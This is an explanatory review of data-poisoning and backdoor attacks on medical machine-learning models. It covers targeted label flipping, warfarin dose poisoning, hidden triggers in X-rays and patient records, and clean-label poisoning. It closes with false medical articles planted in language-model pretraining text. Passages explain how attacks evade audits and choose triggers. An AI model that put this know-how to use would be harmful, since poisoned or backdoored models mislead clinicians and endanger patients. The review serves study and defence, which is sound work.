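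Forty missing events are slightly less than one standard deviation of the overall count, so they look like chance. They are five standard deviations of the subgroup's count, but only someone who knows the subgroup's expected rate would notice.

A model that fits the subgroup separately will now estimate its members' risk at 10%. If doctors offer preventive treatment above 15%, the typical member no longer qualifies. In a random test split of the same records, the recorded rate is also about 10%, so the model looks well calibrated.

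The influence formula comes fairly close to this result. Logistic regression works in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and a 20% risk corresponds to −1.39. For a parameter that describes this subgroup alone, $n$ times the Hessian is 400 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 64, so each changed label lowers the log-odds by 1/64, or about 0.016. Forty changes lower them by 0.625, which gives a risk of 11.8%, while refitting the model gives exactly 10%. The formula underestimates the drop because the curvature shrinks as the risk falls, so each change moves the estimate further than the last. For all 20,000 patients together, $n$ times the Hessian is 1,800, so one changed label moves the subgroup's estimate about 28 times as far as the overall one.

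This attack depends on the model being able to treat the subgroup separately. Suppose the subgroup is patients over 80 with kidney disease, and the model has one term for age and another for kidney disease but none for the combination. The false labels then shift both terms, which spreads the damage thinly over everyone who is old or has kidney disease. Decision trees and neural networks can learn the combination without anyone specifying it, which makes them more accurate on clean data but also easier to attack in this way.

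### Why random errors usually do less harm

Hospital data is full of wrong labels, and most models survive them. In the same dataset, the effect of 40 wrong labels depends almost entirely on where they fall:

| Labels changed | Recorded risk, all patients | Recorded risk, subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| 40 of the subgroup's events | 9.8% | 10% |
| 40 events chosen at random from all 2,000 | 9.8% | 19.6% |
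| 40 records chosen at random, flipped either way | 10.2% | 20.1% |

The random rows show averages. When a careless clerk misses 40 events across the hospital, an average of only 1.6 belong to the subgroup.

Even a lot of random noise leaves something useful intact. If every label has the same chance $q$ of being wrong, a true risk $p$ appears in the data as

$$p' = p(1-q) + (1-p)q = q + (1-2q)\,p$$

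With 20% of labels wrong, a true risk of 20% looks like 32% and a true risk of 10% looks like 26%. These errors would matter a great deal in a risk score, but the patient at higher risk still has the higher number for any $q$ below one half. A model that only has to pick the more likely of two classes can therefore tolerate a good deal of noise. The insider's 40 changes do break the ranking, because they make patients at twice the average risk appear to have the same risk as everyone else.

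*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measured how flipping 5% to 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digit images affected accuracy. With 20% flipped, logistic regression lost about 7 percentage points. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points at any level tested.

An attacker can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, derived a rule for choosing them. At each training step, the attacker calculates how far each possible flip would turn the average gradient away from the direction it would take with unaltered labels, then makes the flips that turn it furthest, so they all shift it the same way. On standard image benchmarks, these flips did substantially more damage than the same number of random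 ones, and altering 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also found that, for the same total number of label flips, an attacker who can reach many records and change a few of them can do more harm than one who can reach few and change most. In a hospital, that would make a coder with access to the whole database more dangerous than one confined to a single clinic. However, their attacker sees the model's parameters throughout training and picks new labels at every step, whereas a coder changes a record once and never sees the model, so the measured damage is closer to a worst case than to what a coder could do.

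Random noise does less harm only because it is spread out. Hospitals can't assume their own errors are spread out, since clinical errors are often concentrated in particular patient groups too.

### Records designed to do damage

An attacker who can also change the inputs has more options. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov were the first to show how to calculate a harmful training example for a support vector machine, a widely used type of model, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, so a few examples near the boundary largely determine its position.

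The attack starts by copying a genuine example and giving the copy the wrong label. It then changes the copy's input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's loss on a separate set of cases, and updates the model after every step. It stops when further changes barely increase that loss.

Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one designed image, a poisoning rate of 1%, raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The starting image, which had only a flipped label, raised it much less. Results varied a lot between runs because the training sets were so small. The attacker also knew the training data and could set the image's label. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often can't set labels when trusted people do the labelling. A year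 earlier, the same three researchers studied wrong labels alone in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) and proposed a simple correction to the model's table of similarities between examples.

Soon afterwards, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) applied the method to medical data in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*. They designed generic attacks that worked in tests with six learning algorithms and five health care datasets. Their countermeasure tracks several accuracy measures and raises an alarm when one deviates. This is a sensible check against indiscriminate poisoning, but it would probably miss the 40 changed labels above unless one of the measures covered the subgroup.

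### Warfarin doses and the TRIM defence

An attacker has more false labels to choose from when a model predicts a dose than when it predicts one of two classes, because the label can be any plausible number. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) studied this for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. One of their three datasets covers patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely with genes, age and other drugs. Patients can bleed if the dose is too high or develop clots if it is too low.

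Their strongest attack copies random patients, moves the recorded doses to the opposite end of the range, and then adjusts both the inputs and the doses step by step to increase the model's error. The invented patients stay within the range of the real data. In the warfarin test there were roughly 470 real training records and around 100 invented ones, a poisoning rate of 20%. The researchers then compared the predicted doses with the original ones for two common forms of linear regression, ridge and LASSO, which both penalize large weights:

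| Share of patients | Dose change of at least (ridge) | Dose change of at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

For a patient who should get 30 mg a week, the median in this dataset, a 139% increase would raise the dose to about 72 mg. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half of the patients still had their dose changed by at least 75%. Jagielski and colleagues call some of these figures averages in their text, but their table lists percentiles.

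The attacker didn't need the hospital's own records. When Jagielski and colleagues designed the poisoned records on a substitute dataset, the damage to the warfarin models was at least as large. They also built a much faster but usually somewhat less effective attack that needs only the averages of the training data, the correlations between inputs and the ability to query the model.

This poisoning is indiscriminate, and a model that more than doubles the dose for half its patients would fail any test on clean data. Doctors also adjust warfarin doses using regular blood tests. A more realistic attacker would aim for a moderate error in a few patients, but Jagielski and colleagues left that attack to future work.

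Their defence, TRIM, exploits the fact that harmful records tend to lie far from the line that fits the honest ones:

1. Fit the model to all the records, including any poisoned ones.
2. Calculate each record's error, the gap between the recorded dose and the predicted one.
3. Keep the $n$ records with the smallest errors, where $n$ is the presumed number of honest records.
4. Refit the model to those records only.
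5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops changing.

A record that TRIM drops in one round can return in a later one, once the line has moved. Across the three datasets and all the attacks, the median increase in squared error with TRIM was only 6.1%, though a fifth of the attacks still raised it by more than 27.2%. Older methods for handling outliers did much worse, and one of them sometimes gave larger errors than no defence at all. (An early version of the paper had better results for TRIM because of a bug. These are the corrected figures.)

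Jagielski and colleagues also proved that if the poisoned records number a fifth of the honest ones and TRIM finds the best possible subset, the error on most of the honest data can't exceed 1.25 times the error of an unpoisoned model, leaving aside the penalty on large weights. But TRIM may settle on a worse subset, and for one dataset the error reached 2.39 times that of the unpoisoned model. The user must also say in advance how many records are poisoned, which a hospital wouldn't know.

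The same rule would remove the wrong records in the case of the 40 changed labels. Once the model predicts a 10% risk for the subgroup, a false "no complication" label has an error of 0.1, while each of the 40 real complications that remain has an error of 0.9. Dropping the records that fit worst would remove real complications and lower the subgroup's predicted risk further. TRIM is a good defence against extreme values in a dosing model, but it could worsen a targeted attack on a risk model.

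### Missed pneumonia in chosen patient groups

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested targeted label flipping on a public dataset of 26,684 real chest X-rays labeled for signs of pneumonia. They defined 17 patient groups by sex, age and combinations of the two. In each experiment, they changed between 5% and 100% of one group's positive labels to "no finding". They then trained a convolutional neural network and tested it on images with the original labels.

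The miss rate, the share of pneumonia cases that the model fails to detect, rose in the targeted group without a significant change in overall performance. Among age groups, patients up to 20 were the most vulnerable and those aged 40 to 60 the least in all three network designs tested. The youngest group supplied only about 6% of the training images, so flipping all its positive labels changed fewer than 6% of the labels in the dataset. Whether male or female patients were more vulnerable depended on the network design.

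The harm often spread to similar patients. Flipping labels for patients aged 60 to 80 also raised the miss rate for those aged 40 to 60, relative to the model's overall rate. The bias mostly carried over to two large X-ray collections from other hospitals, so the model had learned something about the patients and not just about one dataset. It did not carry over for the youngest group because those collections include no children.

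The attack significantly raised the miss rate in the youngest group, and anyone who had that group's miss rate from a clean model could see the difference, so Kulkarni and colleagues go too far in calling the attack undetectable. Detection is harder for a hospital with no clean model for comparison. With half of the group's positive labels flipped, the model still missed pneumonia slightly less often in young patients than in patients overall. With three quarters flipped, it missed slightly more, and neither gap was statistically significant. At some fraction in between, the two miss rates would be equal, and the model would pass an audit that compares them. *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (2026), on predicting Parkinson's disease, measures bias as the difference in average error between groups. Such a measure could be near zero for a model that had performed better in one group until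 an attacker removed that advantage.

The attack also required flipping many labels. Changing half of the positive labels halved the recorded risk in the worked example, but the X-ray model still did reasonably well on young patients. This is probably because pneumonia looks similar at different ages, so the network kept learning it from older patients with correct labels. The attack's reliability also varied by group. By the researchers' measure, it had no effect on female patients up to age 20, who supplied only about 430 training images. The researchers left out patients over 80 because there were too few to draw conclusions. They chose which labels to flip at random within each group, so an attacker who selected them more carefully might need to flip fewer.

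### Models that read the records directly

Tabular foundation models remove the training step from this process because a developer trains them in advance, mostly on artificial tables. To make a prediction, the model takes as input the new case and a set of labeled rows, called the context. If a hospital connected such a model to its live patient database, a changed record could affect the next prediction.

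Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the simplest attack on two of these models, TabICL and TabPFN. The attacker picks a case, copies its row exactly, gives the copy the wrong label and puts it in the context in place of another row. Across 30 public datasets, with at most 2,400 rows of context, one such copy reversed 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the right label reversed almost none, so the false label caused the reversals. Performance on other cases hardly changed.

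Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows. The attack almost always worked on a random forest and hardly ever on logistic regression, although the random forest was the more robust of the two under untargeted label flips. This is probably because a decision tree can sort patients into very small groups, where one exact copy can strongly affect the prediction, while logistic regression fits a few parameters to all patients at once. A hospital that chose a random forest because it tolerates noisy labels would be more vulnerable to an attack on a single patient.

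The datasets were general ones, not hospital records. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines broader label flipping in the same kind of model, but its rows are labeled malicious or benign and don't describe patients. In a hospital, Alparslan's attacker would need to know the patient's exact values before the model makes its prediction. An exact copy is also easy to detect, and Alparslan chose it to show the weakness rather than to evade checks. But the attacker can delete the copy after the prediction. Unless the hospital records which rows were used for each prediction, an investigator would find a wrong prediction but no sign of tampering in the model or the database.

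## Hidden triggers in medical images and patient records

False labels harm every patient of the affected kind, so a hospital that tests the right group can see the damage. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model makes the attacker's error only when the input contains a trigger, which a hospital's own test cases normally lack. The idea dates from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which looked at companies that pay someone else to train a network. Using handwritten digits and traffic signs, the paper showed that a dishonest contractor could deliver a network that did as well as the best ones on the client's test data but misread inputs the contractor chose.

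### How a model learns a second rule

Suppose an attacker wants a pneumonia detector to clear certain patients.

1. The attacker adds the same small mark to some of the training X-rays and changes their labels to "no pneumonia".
2. The hospital trains the model as usual. From most of the images the model learns what pneumonia looks like. From the marked ones it learns that the mark means "no pneumonia", whatever the lungs look like.
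3. The hospital tests the model on X-rays without the mark, and the results look normal.
4. Somebody adds the mark to a new patient's X-ray, and the model clears the patient.

The results also look normal if the test images come from the same contaminated dataset, because any marked ones have the attacker's label.

Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, write the training problem as a clean part plus a triggered part:

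$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_c} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\, y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_p} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\mathcal{B}(x)),\, \eta(y))$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction for image $x$, $\mathcal{D}_c$ holds the clean examples, and $\mathcal{D}_p$ holds the ones the attacker poisons. $\mathcal{B}(x)$ is the image with the trigger added, and $\eta(y)$ is the label the attacker gives it. The hospital's software adds up the loss over all the images without distinguishing the poisoned ones from the clean ones.

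A model can make both sums small because they make demands on different inputs. Even logistic regression can do it. Let $s$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and give it its own parameter $v$:

$$\text{log-odds of pneumonia} = w \cdot x + v\,s$$

In every clean example $s$ is 0, so $v$ has no effect on the clean loss. The poisoned examples are all labeled "no pneumonia", so they push $v$ down. At $v = -10$, a patient whose predicted probability of pneumonia is 98% without the mark gets 0.2% with it. The previous section showed that a parameter moves furthest when few records affect it, and only the attacker's records affect $v$.

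An image network has no ready-made input $s$, but it has millions of parameters, and a fixed mark is much easier for it to detect than pneumonia. The attacker also avoids the hard two-level search for the most harmful changes, because almost any consistent mark works.

### X-rays, skin lesions and CT scans

*Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) tests a hidden trigger, a tiny black square, on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 diseases. *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection* (Matsuo and Takemoto, 2021) describes attacks on COVID-Net, an open-source network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia.

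Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, hid the trigger in the image's frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and each wave has a strength and a position. Feng and colleagues blended the strengths of the coarse waves from an unrelated photograph into each medical image and left the positions alone, so the anatomy stays in place and the result looks close to the original.

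| Study | Task | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Performance without the trigger (clean model in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues | 14 diseases on chest X-rays | 40% | Nearly 100% | AUROC 0.82–0.85 (0.85) |
| Matsuo and Takemoto | COVID-19 on chest X-rays | 10% | 85–100% | Accuracy slightly lower |
| Feng and colleagues | Eight kinds of skin lesion | 10% | 99.5% | Accuracy 85.4% (86.2%) |
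| Feng and colleagues | Outlining kidney tumours on CT | 30% | 71% of tumour pixels | Overlap with true tumour 54.5% (56.2%) |
| Feng and colleagues | Finding image artefacts in endoscopy | 20% | 17% of artefacts | Average precision 19.5% (19.4%) |

(AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

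Classification was easy to attack. On skin lesions, a plain white patch worked slightly better than the hidden frequency trigger. Tumour outlining is harder to attack because the model has to give the wrong answer at each pixel, and the endoscopy attack mostly failed.

These poisoning rates are very high, though, and nobody could alter 40% of a hospital's archive unnoticed. Feng and colleagues also found that blending in other photographs set off the backdoor 83% of the time. They reduced this to 7% by adding a second batch of altered images, as large as the poisoned one, that had different photographs blended in but kept their correct labels. Counting both batches, about 20% of the training images in the skin experiment were altered.

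Attack success rates also need to be compared with a clean model's results. Nwadike and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave the target disease a probability of at least 0.6, but their clean model also met that threshold 57% of the time at its worst point in training. At a threshold of 0.9, the clean model's rate fell to 27% while the poisoned model's stayed near 100%, which is much better evidence of a working backdoor.

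Matsuo and Takemoto's attack success rate counts every test image that the model assigned to the target class, including the third of the images that belonged there. When they fine-tuned the backdoored network on 6,980 clean X-rays, as a user who downloaded it might, the rate was between 60% and 80%. If the model classified the target class itself correctly, it misclassified roughly 40% to 70% of the other images, so much of the backdoor survived, but less than the reported rate suggests. When the attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a particular one, fine-tuning cut the success rate to about 10%.

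A more recent experiment suggests that a backdoor is harder to embed when the medical task itself is harder to learn. *Birds look like cars* (2025) tested an attack on an image classifier designed to explain its own decisions, using skin lesion images and bone X-rays. The backdoor was considerably harder to embed with the bone X-rays, apparently because models have trouble learning anything from that dataset.

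### Missing values in patient records

Many of the values an attacker might use as a trigger look odd in a patient record, such as a blood pressure of 300. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, therefore used the pattern of which values were missing as the trigger.

One attack on patient records targets models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. It was tested on intensive care records from MIMIC-III, a public dataset from one American hospital. Each patient's record is a table of 17 measurements over 48 hours, or 816 cells, and on average 57% of the cells are empty. Developers fill the gaps with the last known value or a standard one. They often also give the model a second table, called a mask, that records which cells staff actually measured. The attacker deletes some values and fills in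 others to create a chosen pattern of gaps, which serves as the trigger, and reverses the record's label.

This took far fewer poisoned examples than the image attacks. Against a linear model, the simplest of the four tested, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with a poisoning rate of 0.4%. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers, which altered the values themselves, needed a rate of 3%. Performance on clean records fell by an average of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Joe and colleagues attribute the low poisoning rate to the trigger's simplicity. The mask is the same in every poisoned record and goes straight into the model, much like $s$ in the formula above.

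The attack could be noticeable when the attacker wanted to hide deaths. Only 13.5% of the training patients had died, so poisoning 5% of the records gave more than a third of the deaths a false label, and the model became worse at recognising real ones.

Joe and colleagues also aimed the backdoor at patients who weighed over 80 kg. They added the trigger to the records of heavier patients with false labels and lighter patients with correct ones, so that the model had to learn the combination of trigger and weight. This mostly worked, though less well on the two simplest models when the aim was to hide deaths. The attack depends on the mask, which shows the model which values are missing. A hospital can choose to build its model without that input, which leaves the model little to learn the trigger from.

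### Models that match images with text

Newer medical image models often learn from images paired with written reports. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the text, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together. To classify an X-ray, the model compares it with a short description of each diagnosis and picks the closest.

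MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, matches each image with any text that has the same diagnosis, not just the image's own report. This makes better use of scarce data, but it also means that one mislabeled image is matched with many wrong texts. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* by adding a trigger to some images and changing their labels. With a small patch as the trigger, the attack success rate was 98% on a COVID-19 dataset, while accuracy on images without the trigger stayed between 75% and 79%. The attack success rate rose above 99% when the attacker first tampered with the model's parameters directly (model poisoning).

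On a pneumonia dataset, the patch triggers succeeded only 34% to 63% of the time. That test had two classes, and Jin and colleagues report no rate for a clean model, so the lower figures may mean the triggers had very little effect. Triggers hidden in the image frequencies succeeded more than 90% of the time on both datasets.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how much data was poisoned. The abstract gives 0.05%, the results section 0.5% for the frequency triggers, and the conclusion 5%. The appendix lists proportions from 0.05 to 0.2, and the published algorithm uses such a proportion as the probability of poisoning each image. The true rate was therefore probably between 5% and 20%, and the abstract's 0.05% looks like a misplaced decimal point.

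Khan and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, on four image-text models and six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides. They attacked prompt learning, a way of adapting a large model to a new task that takes little compute. The model stays fixed, and training adjusts only the prompt, a short string of numbers that replaces the hand-written wording in front of each diagnosis. They used 32 labeled images per class and poisoned 5% of them, which is about three images for a task with two classes.

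The attack, BAPLe, adjusts the prompt and the trigger together, so each fits the other. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and 82% of the time in the other. In eleven combinations, accuracy on clean images was at most three percentage points below that of an unpoisoned prompt. With MedCLIP on a set of X-rays from MIMIC, it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%. A prompt has few numbers to adjust, so training it to classify clean images correctly can conflict with training it to respond to the trigger.

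This attack requires the attacker to train the prompt. Khan and colleagues imagine the attacker as a dishonest company that adapts models for hospitals, or someone who uploads finished prompts to a public site. An insider who can only alter images more closely resembles the attacker in the older, fixed-trigger attacks they use for comparison. The results of those attacks varied much more. A simple patch succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time on one X-ray model, BioMedCLIP, but only 28% to 51% of the time on MedCLIP with the same three datasets. On one set of bowel cancer slides, it succeeded 15% of the time.

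A poisoned prompt can also work on a model it wasn't made for. Prompts and triggers made for MedCLIP lost less than ten percentage points of their success rate on BioMedCLIP, but those made for BioMedCLIP were much less effective on MedCLIP. Between the two tissue-slide models, PLIP and QuiltNet, the result depended on the dataset. A hospital can't assume that a prompt is safe just because its model differs from the one the prompt came with.

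Other models describe the image in words instead of choosing from a list. In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave two such models backdoors that change only part of the answer, by swapping one word for another or adding a sentence to a correct description. Their medical example is a report that describes the patient's condition accurately and then recommends a harmful drug. Earlier attacks on these models often produced the same fixed text for every triggered image, which a user would soon notice. A doctor who checks the description against the scan and finds it correct may well trust the rest. The attacker here develops or supplies the model and trains it directly, so this too goes beyond poisoning a dataset.

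### Poisoned images with correct labels

A radiologist who reviewed the training data could catch most of the attacks above, because the labels are wrong. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to do without false labels. The attacker picks a target image $t$ that the model should get wrong and an ordinary image $b$ from the class it should be mistaken for. The poisoned image is then

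$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

where $f$ gives the list of features that the network calculates just before its final decision. The second term keeps the poisoned image looking like $b$, so a reviewer gives it $b$'s label and is right to do so. The first term makes its features nearly the same as the target's. In a medical version, $b$ might be a healthy scan and $t$ a scan with a tumour. Training moves the boundary between the classes until the poisoned image is on the healthy side, and the target, which has almost the same features, ends up there too.

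Shafahi and colleagues tested targeted poisoning on photographs of dogs and fish, training only the final classifier of a downloaded network. One poisoned image among about 1,800 was enough to make the classifier mislabel the target image in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The final classifier had more parameters than there were training images, so it could fit every image exactly. Hospitals often adapt downloaded networks to small datasets, so the result is relevant to them, though the experiment used no medical images.

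When the researchers retrained the whole network instead, the attack became much harder. Retraining changed the early layers, which moved the poisoned image's features back towards its own class and away from the target. With about 50 poisoned images, the attack reached success rates of up to 60%.

The attacker doesn't have to alter the target image when the model is in use, so this method needs no trigger. But they need the image before training, which rules out scans that haven't been taken yet. The method suits someone who already has the scan they want misread, such as one they plan to submit later with an insurance claim.

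An attacker can also combine clean labels with a trigger by marking only X-rays of patients who really are healthy. The model may then learn to treat the mark as evidence of health. This is less reliable in principle, because those X-rays already look healthy and the mark does little to help the model classify them.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

The same thing can happen without an attacker. Suppose a hospital's portable X-ray machine prints a small symbol on each image, and staff use the machine for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The symbol then appears more often on X-rays that show pneumonia. Every label is correct, but a model that uses the symbol to predict pneumonia will still have a lower training loss. Researchers call this a shortcut.

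Jin and colleagues point out that ordinary endoscopy images and chest X-rays already contain patches that look like the triggers in backdoor experiments. They describe many such datasets as intrinsically "poisoned" because medical labels are also often wrong. That description goes too far, because wrong labels create a backdoor only if they occur mostly on images with these patches, and they didn't test whether any model had learned to rely on the patches.

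The evidence is better for missing values. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, 2021) reports that several studies have found useful information about a patient's health in patterns of missing data. This makes sense, because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. Developers include the mask to use this information, which also gives Joe and colleagues' attack the input it needs.

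Accidental shortcuts are usually much weaker than planted triggers. If the machine's symbol appears on 20% of X-rays with pneumonia and 5% of those without, it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four, which adds about 1.4 to the log-odds and raises a patient's probability from 10% to 31%. The planted trigger in the earlier example shifts the log-odds by 10 and overrides everything else in the image. It is stronger because an attacker can make the link between mark and label perfect, while real data always contains exceptions that keep the parameter smaller.

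A weak shortcut can still do more harm overall, because it affects every patient whose image has the symbol. It also raises the model's score on test images from the same hospital but fails at hospitals that use their machines differently. Someone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it by adding the symbol to an image, without changing the training data.

### Who adds the trigger?

The main objection to backdoors as a medical threat is that somebody has to get the trigger into a real patient's data, which requires a second intrusion after the one into the training set. Anyone who can edit a patient's scan could also erase the tumour, as Mirsky and colleagues did. That fools both the radiologist and the model, while a small mark in the corner fools only the model. So a backdoor, like poisoning in general, makes little sense for an attacker targeting one victim.

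A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who wants to change many results, because once it is in the model, the same mark works on any image and takes no skill to add. The mark could even be a physical object, so the attacker wouldn't need to break into the hospital's network. *Natural Occlusion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, a paper on pedestrian detectors, cites work that used glasses as the trigger for face recognition systems. A medical equivalent might be something stuck to the patient's skin before the scan, but the medical image attacks in the table above added their triggers to digital files.

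An attacker does not need to add a trigger if the patient data already contain it. Abtahi and colleagues write that triggers in clinical language models can be subtle demographic markers or habits of phrasing, but they did not test this. Joe and colleagues tied their backdoor to body weight, an ordinary characteristic, but it also required an altered pattern of missing values.

*Poisoning the Genome* (2026) provides some experimental support from models trained on DNA sequences, using short patterns that occur naturally in genomes as triggers. In the five combinations of model and trigger where the attack worked, it had no effect until about 0.35% of the training data was poisoned, and it was close to full strength by 1%.

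A model can therefore learn a naturally occurring pattern as a trigger, but in medical imaging, testing might expose the backdoor. Many chest X-rays have a letter L that marks the patient's left side. If that letter were the trigger, it would appear many times in any normal test set, and so would the model's errors. Nwadike and colleagues measured how a model's test performance changed with the share of triggered images. The AUROC was still 0.85 when 1% of the test images had the trigger, but it fell to 0.76 at 10% and 0.66 at 50%.

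A rarer feature would be safer for the attacker. If 2% of a hospital's chest X-rays come from one type of machine and the model misses every case of pneumonia on them, overall sensitivity falls from 90% to about 88%, which could be mistaken for chance in a test with 500 cases. But anyone who calculates sensitivity for each machine will find that it is zero for this one. The backdoor is in effect an attack on a subgroup, like the attacks on age groups that Kulkarni and colleagues tested, and the same checks apply. It is also harder to plant, because genuine X-rays from that machine have correct labels and push $v$ back up.

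The attacker could make the trigger a combination, such as that machine and a patient over 80. If one X-ray in 1,000 fits, a test set of 10,000 contains about ten of them. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, those ten include less than one case on average, so the test doesn't reveal the backdoor. But at a hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, the backdoor would make the model miss pneumonia in about five patients a year. The attacker couldn't choose which patients, and a radiologist looking at the same X-rays might still catch the pneumonia.

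## False medical articles in the text language models learn from

A model may repeat a false statement from its pretraining text to anyone who asks about the topic, without the trigger that a backdoor needs. Much of that text comes from the open web, so the attacker doesn't need access to a hospital.

### How repetition shifts the next word

Each step of pretraining raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. Suppose $n_t$ documents finish a sentence about a drug correctly and $n_f$ finish it with the same false claim. If the model gives the false ending a probability of $p$ and the true one $1-p$, its total loss on these sentences is

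$$-\,n_t \log(1-p) \;-\; n_f \log p$$

which is smallest at

$$p = \frac{n_f}{n_t + n_f}$$

In this simple picture, the model makes the false claim at a rate equal to $p$, the share of training articles on the topic that make it. If an attacker plants 1,000 false articles on a topic with a million accurate ones, $p$ is about 0.1%, but on a topic with only 500 accurate articles, it is about 67%. The poisoning rate, as a share of all the training text, is the same in both cases.

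Experiments broadly support this. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text and the model's chance of recalling it correctly. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained models on competing true and false versions of the same facts. At poisoning rates of 50% to 100%, more than 55% of the answers switched from correct to false. For rare medical topics the argument is still an extrapolation, because research on rare facts had mostly covered general knowledge, as *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) notes.

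Real models also depart from the formula, partly because they forget. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), the log probability of a new fact jumped each time the model was trained on it and then declined. Models also draw on related knowledge, which makes an absurd claim harder to plant. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that implanting a false fact by further training typically took 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, and that less plausible facts needed more.

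The effect of false statements also depends on whether they agree with one another. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%, showing no preference for it. Planted articles that all make the same claim resemble these consistent errors.

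### The attack on The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested data poisoning with medical text. They sorted the parts of The Pile, a popular public collection for training language models, by whether a stranger could plant text there if it were compiled again today. The open parts include Common Crawl (a copy of much of the web), GitHub, Stack Exchange and YouTube subtitles. The protected parts include research papers and abstracts from PubMed, patents and court opinions. They counted Wikipedia as protected because its editors police it, though they acknowledged the well-timed edits that Carlini and colleagues had described. PubMed supplies most of the medical terms in The Pile, but Common Crawl supplies a significant share.

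Alber and colleagues chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. Terms related to depression, stroke and blood pressure were the most common, and specific drug names were among the rarest. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write 5,000 false articles on each of ten topics per field, and left the other topics alone for comparison.

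They then trained one clean model and six poisoned ones from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of a poisoned model's training tokens. At 1%, this was about 314 million tokens, roughly ten times the combined length of the 50,000 articles for one field, so each article appeared about ten times during training. Further experiments targeted vaccines alone at much lower rates, and some used a model with 4 billion parameters and about 105 billion training tokens.

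To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the opening words of a sentence about some aspect of a topic, such as symptoms or treatment, and let it continue. Clinicians read hundreds of these passages, from poisoned and clean models, and judged whether each could harm a patient. At the high poisoning rates, the models wrote harmful text more often about the attacked topics and, TechSpot reports, about other medical topics too. The false articles may have taught the models to write bad medical advice in general, as well as to repeat particular false claims.

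### The result at 0.001%

The best-known figure comes from the attack on vaccines, in which replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with false articles raised harmful content by 4.8%, according to the paper as quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. The 2,000 articles cost $5 to generate. Carew, in a summary for doctors, gives a P value of 0.038, which means a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the poisoning had no effect.

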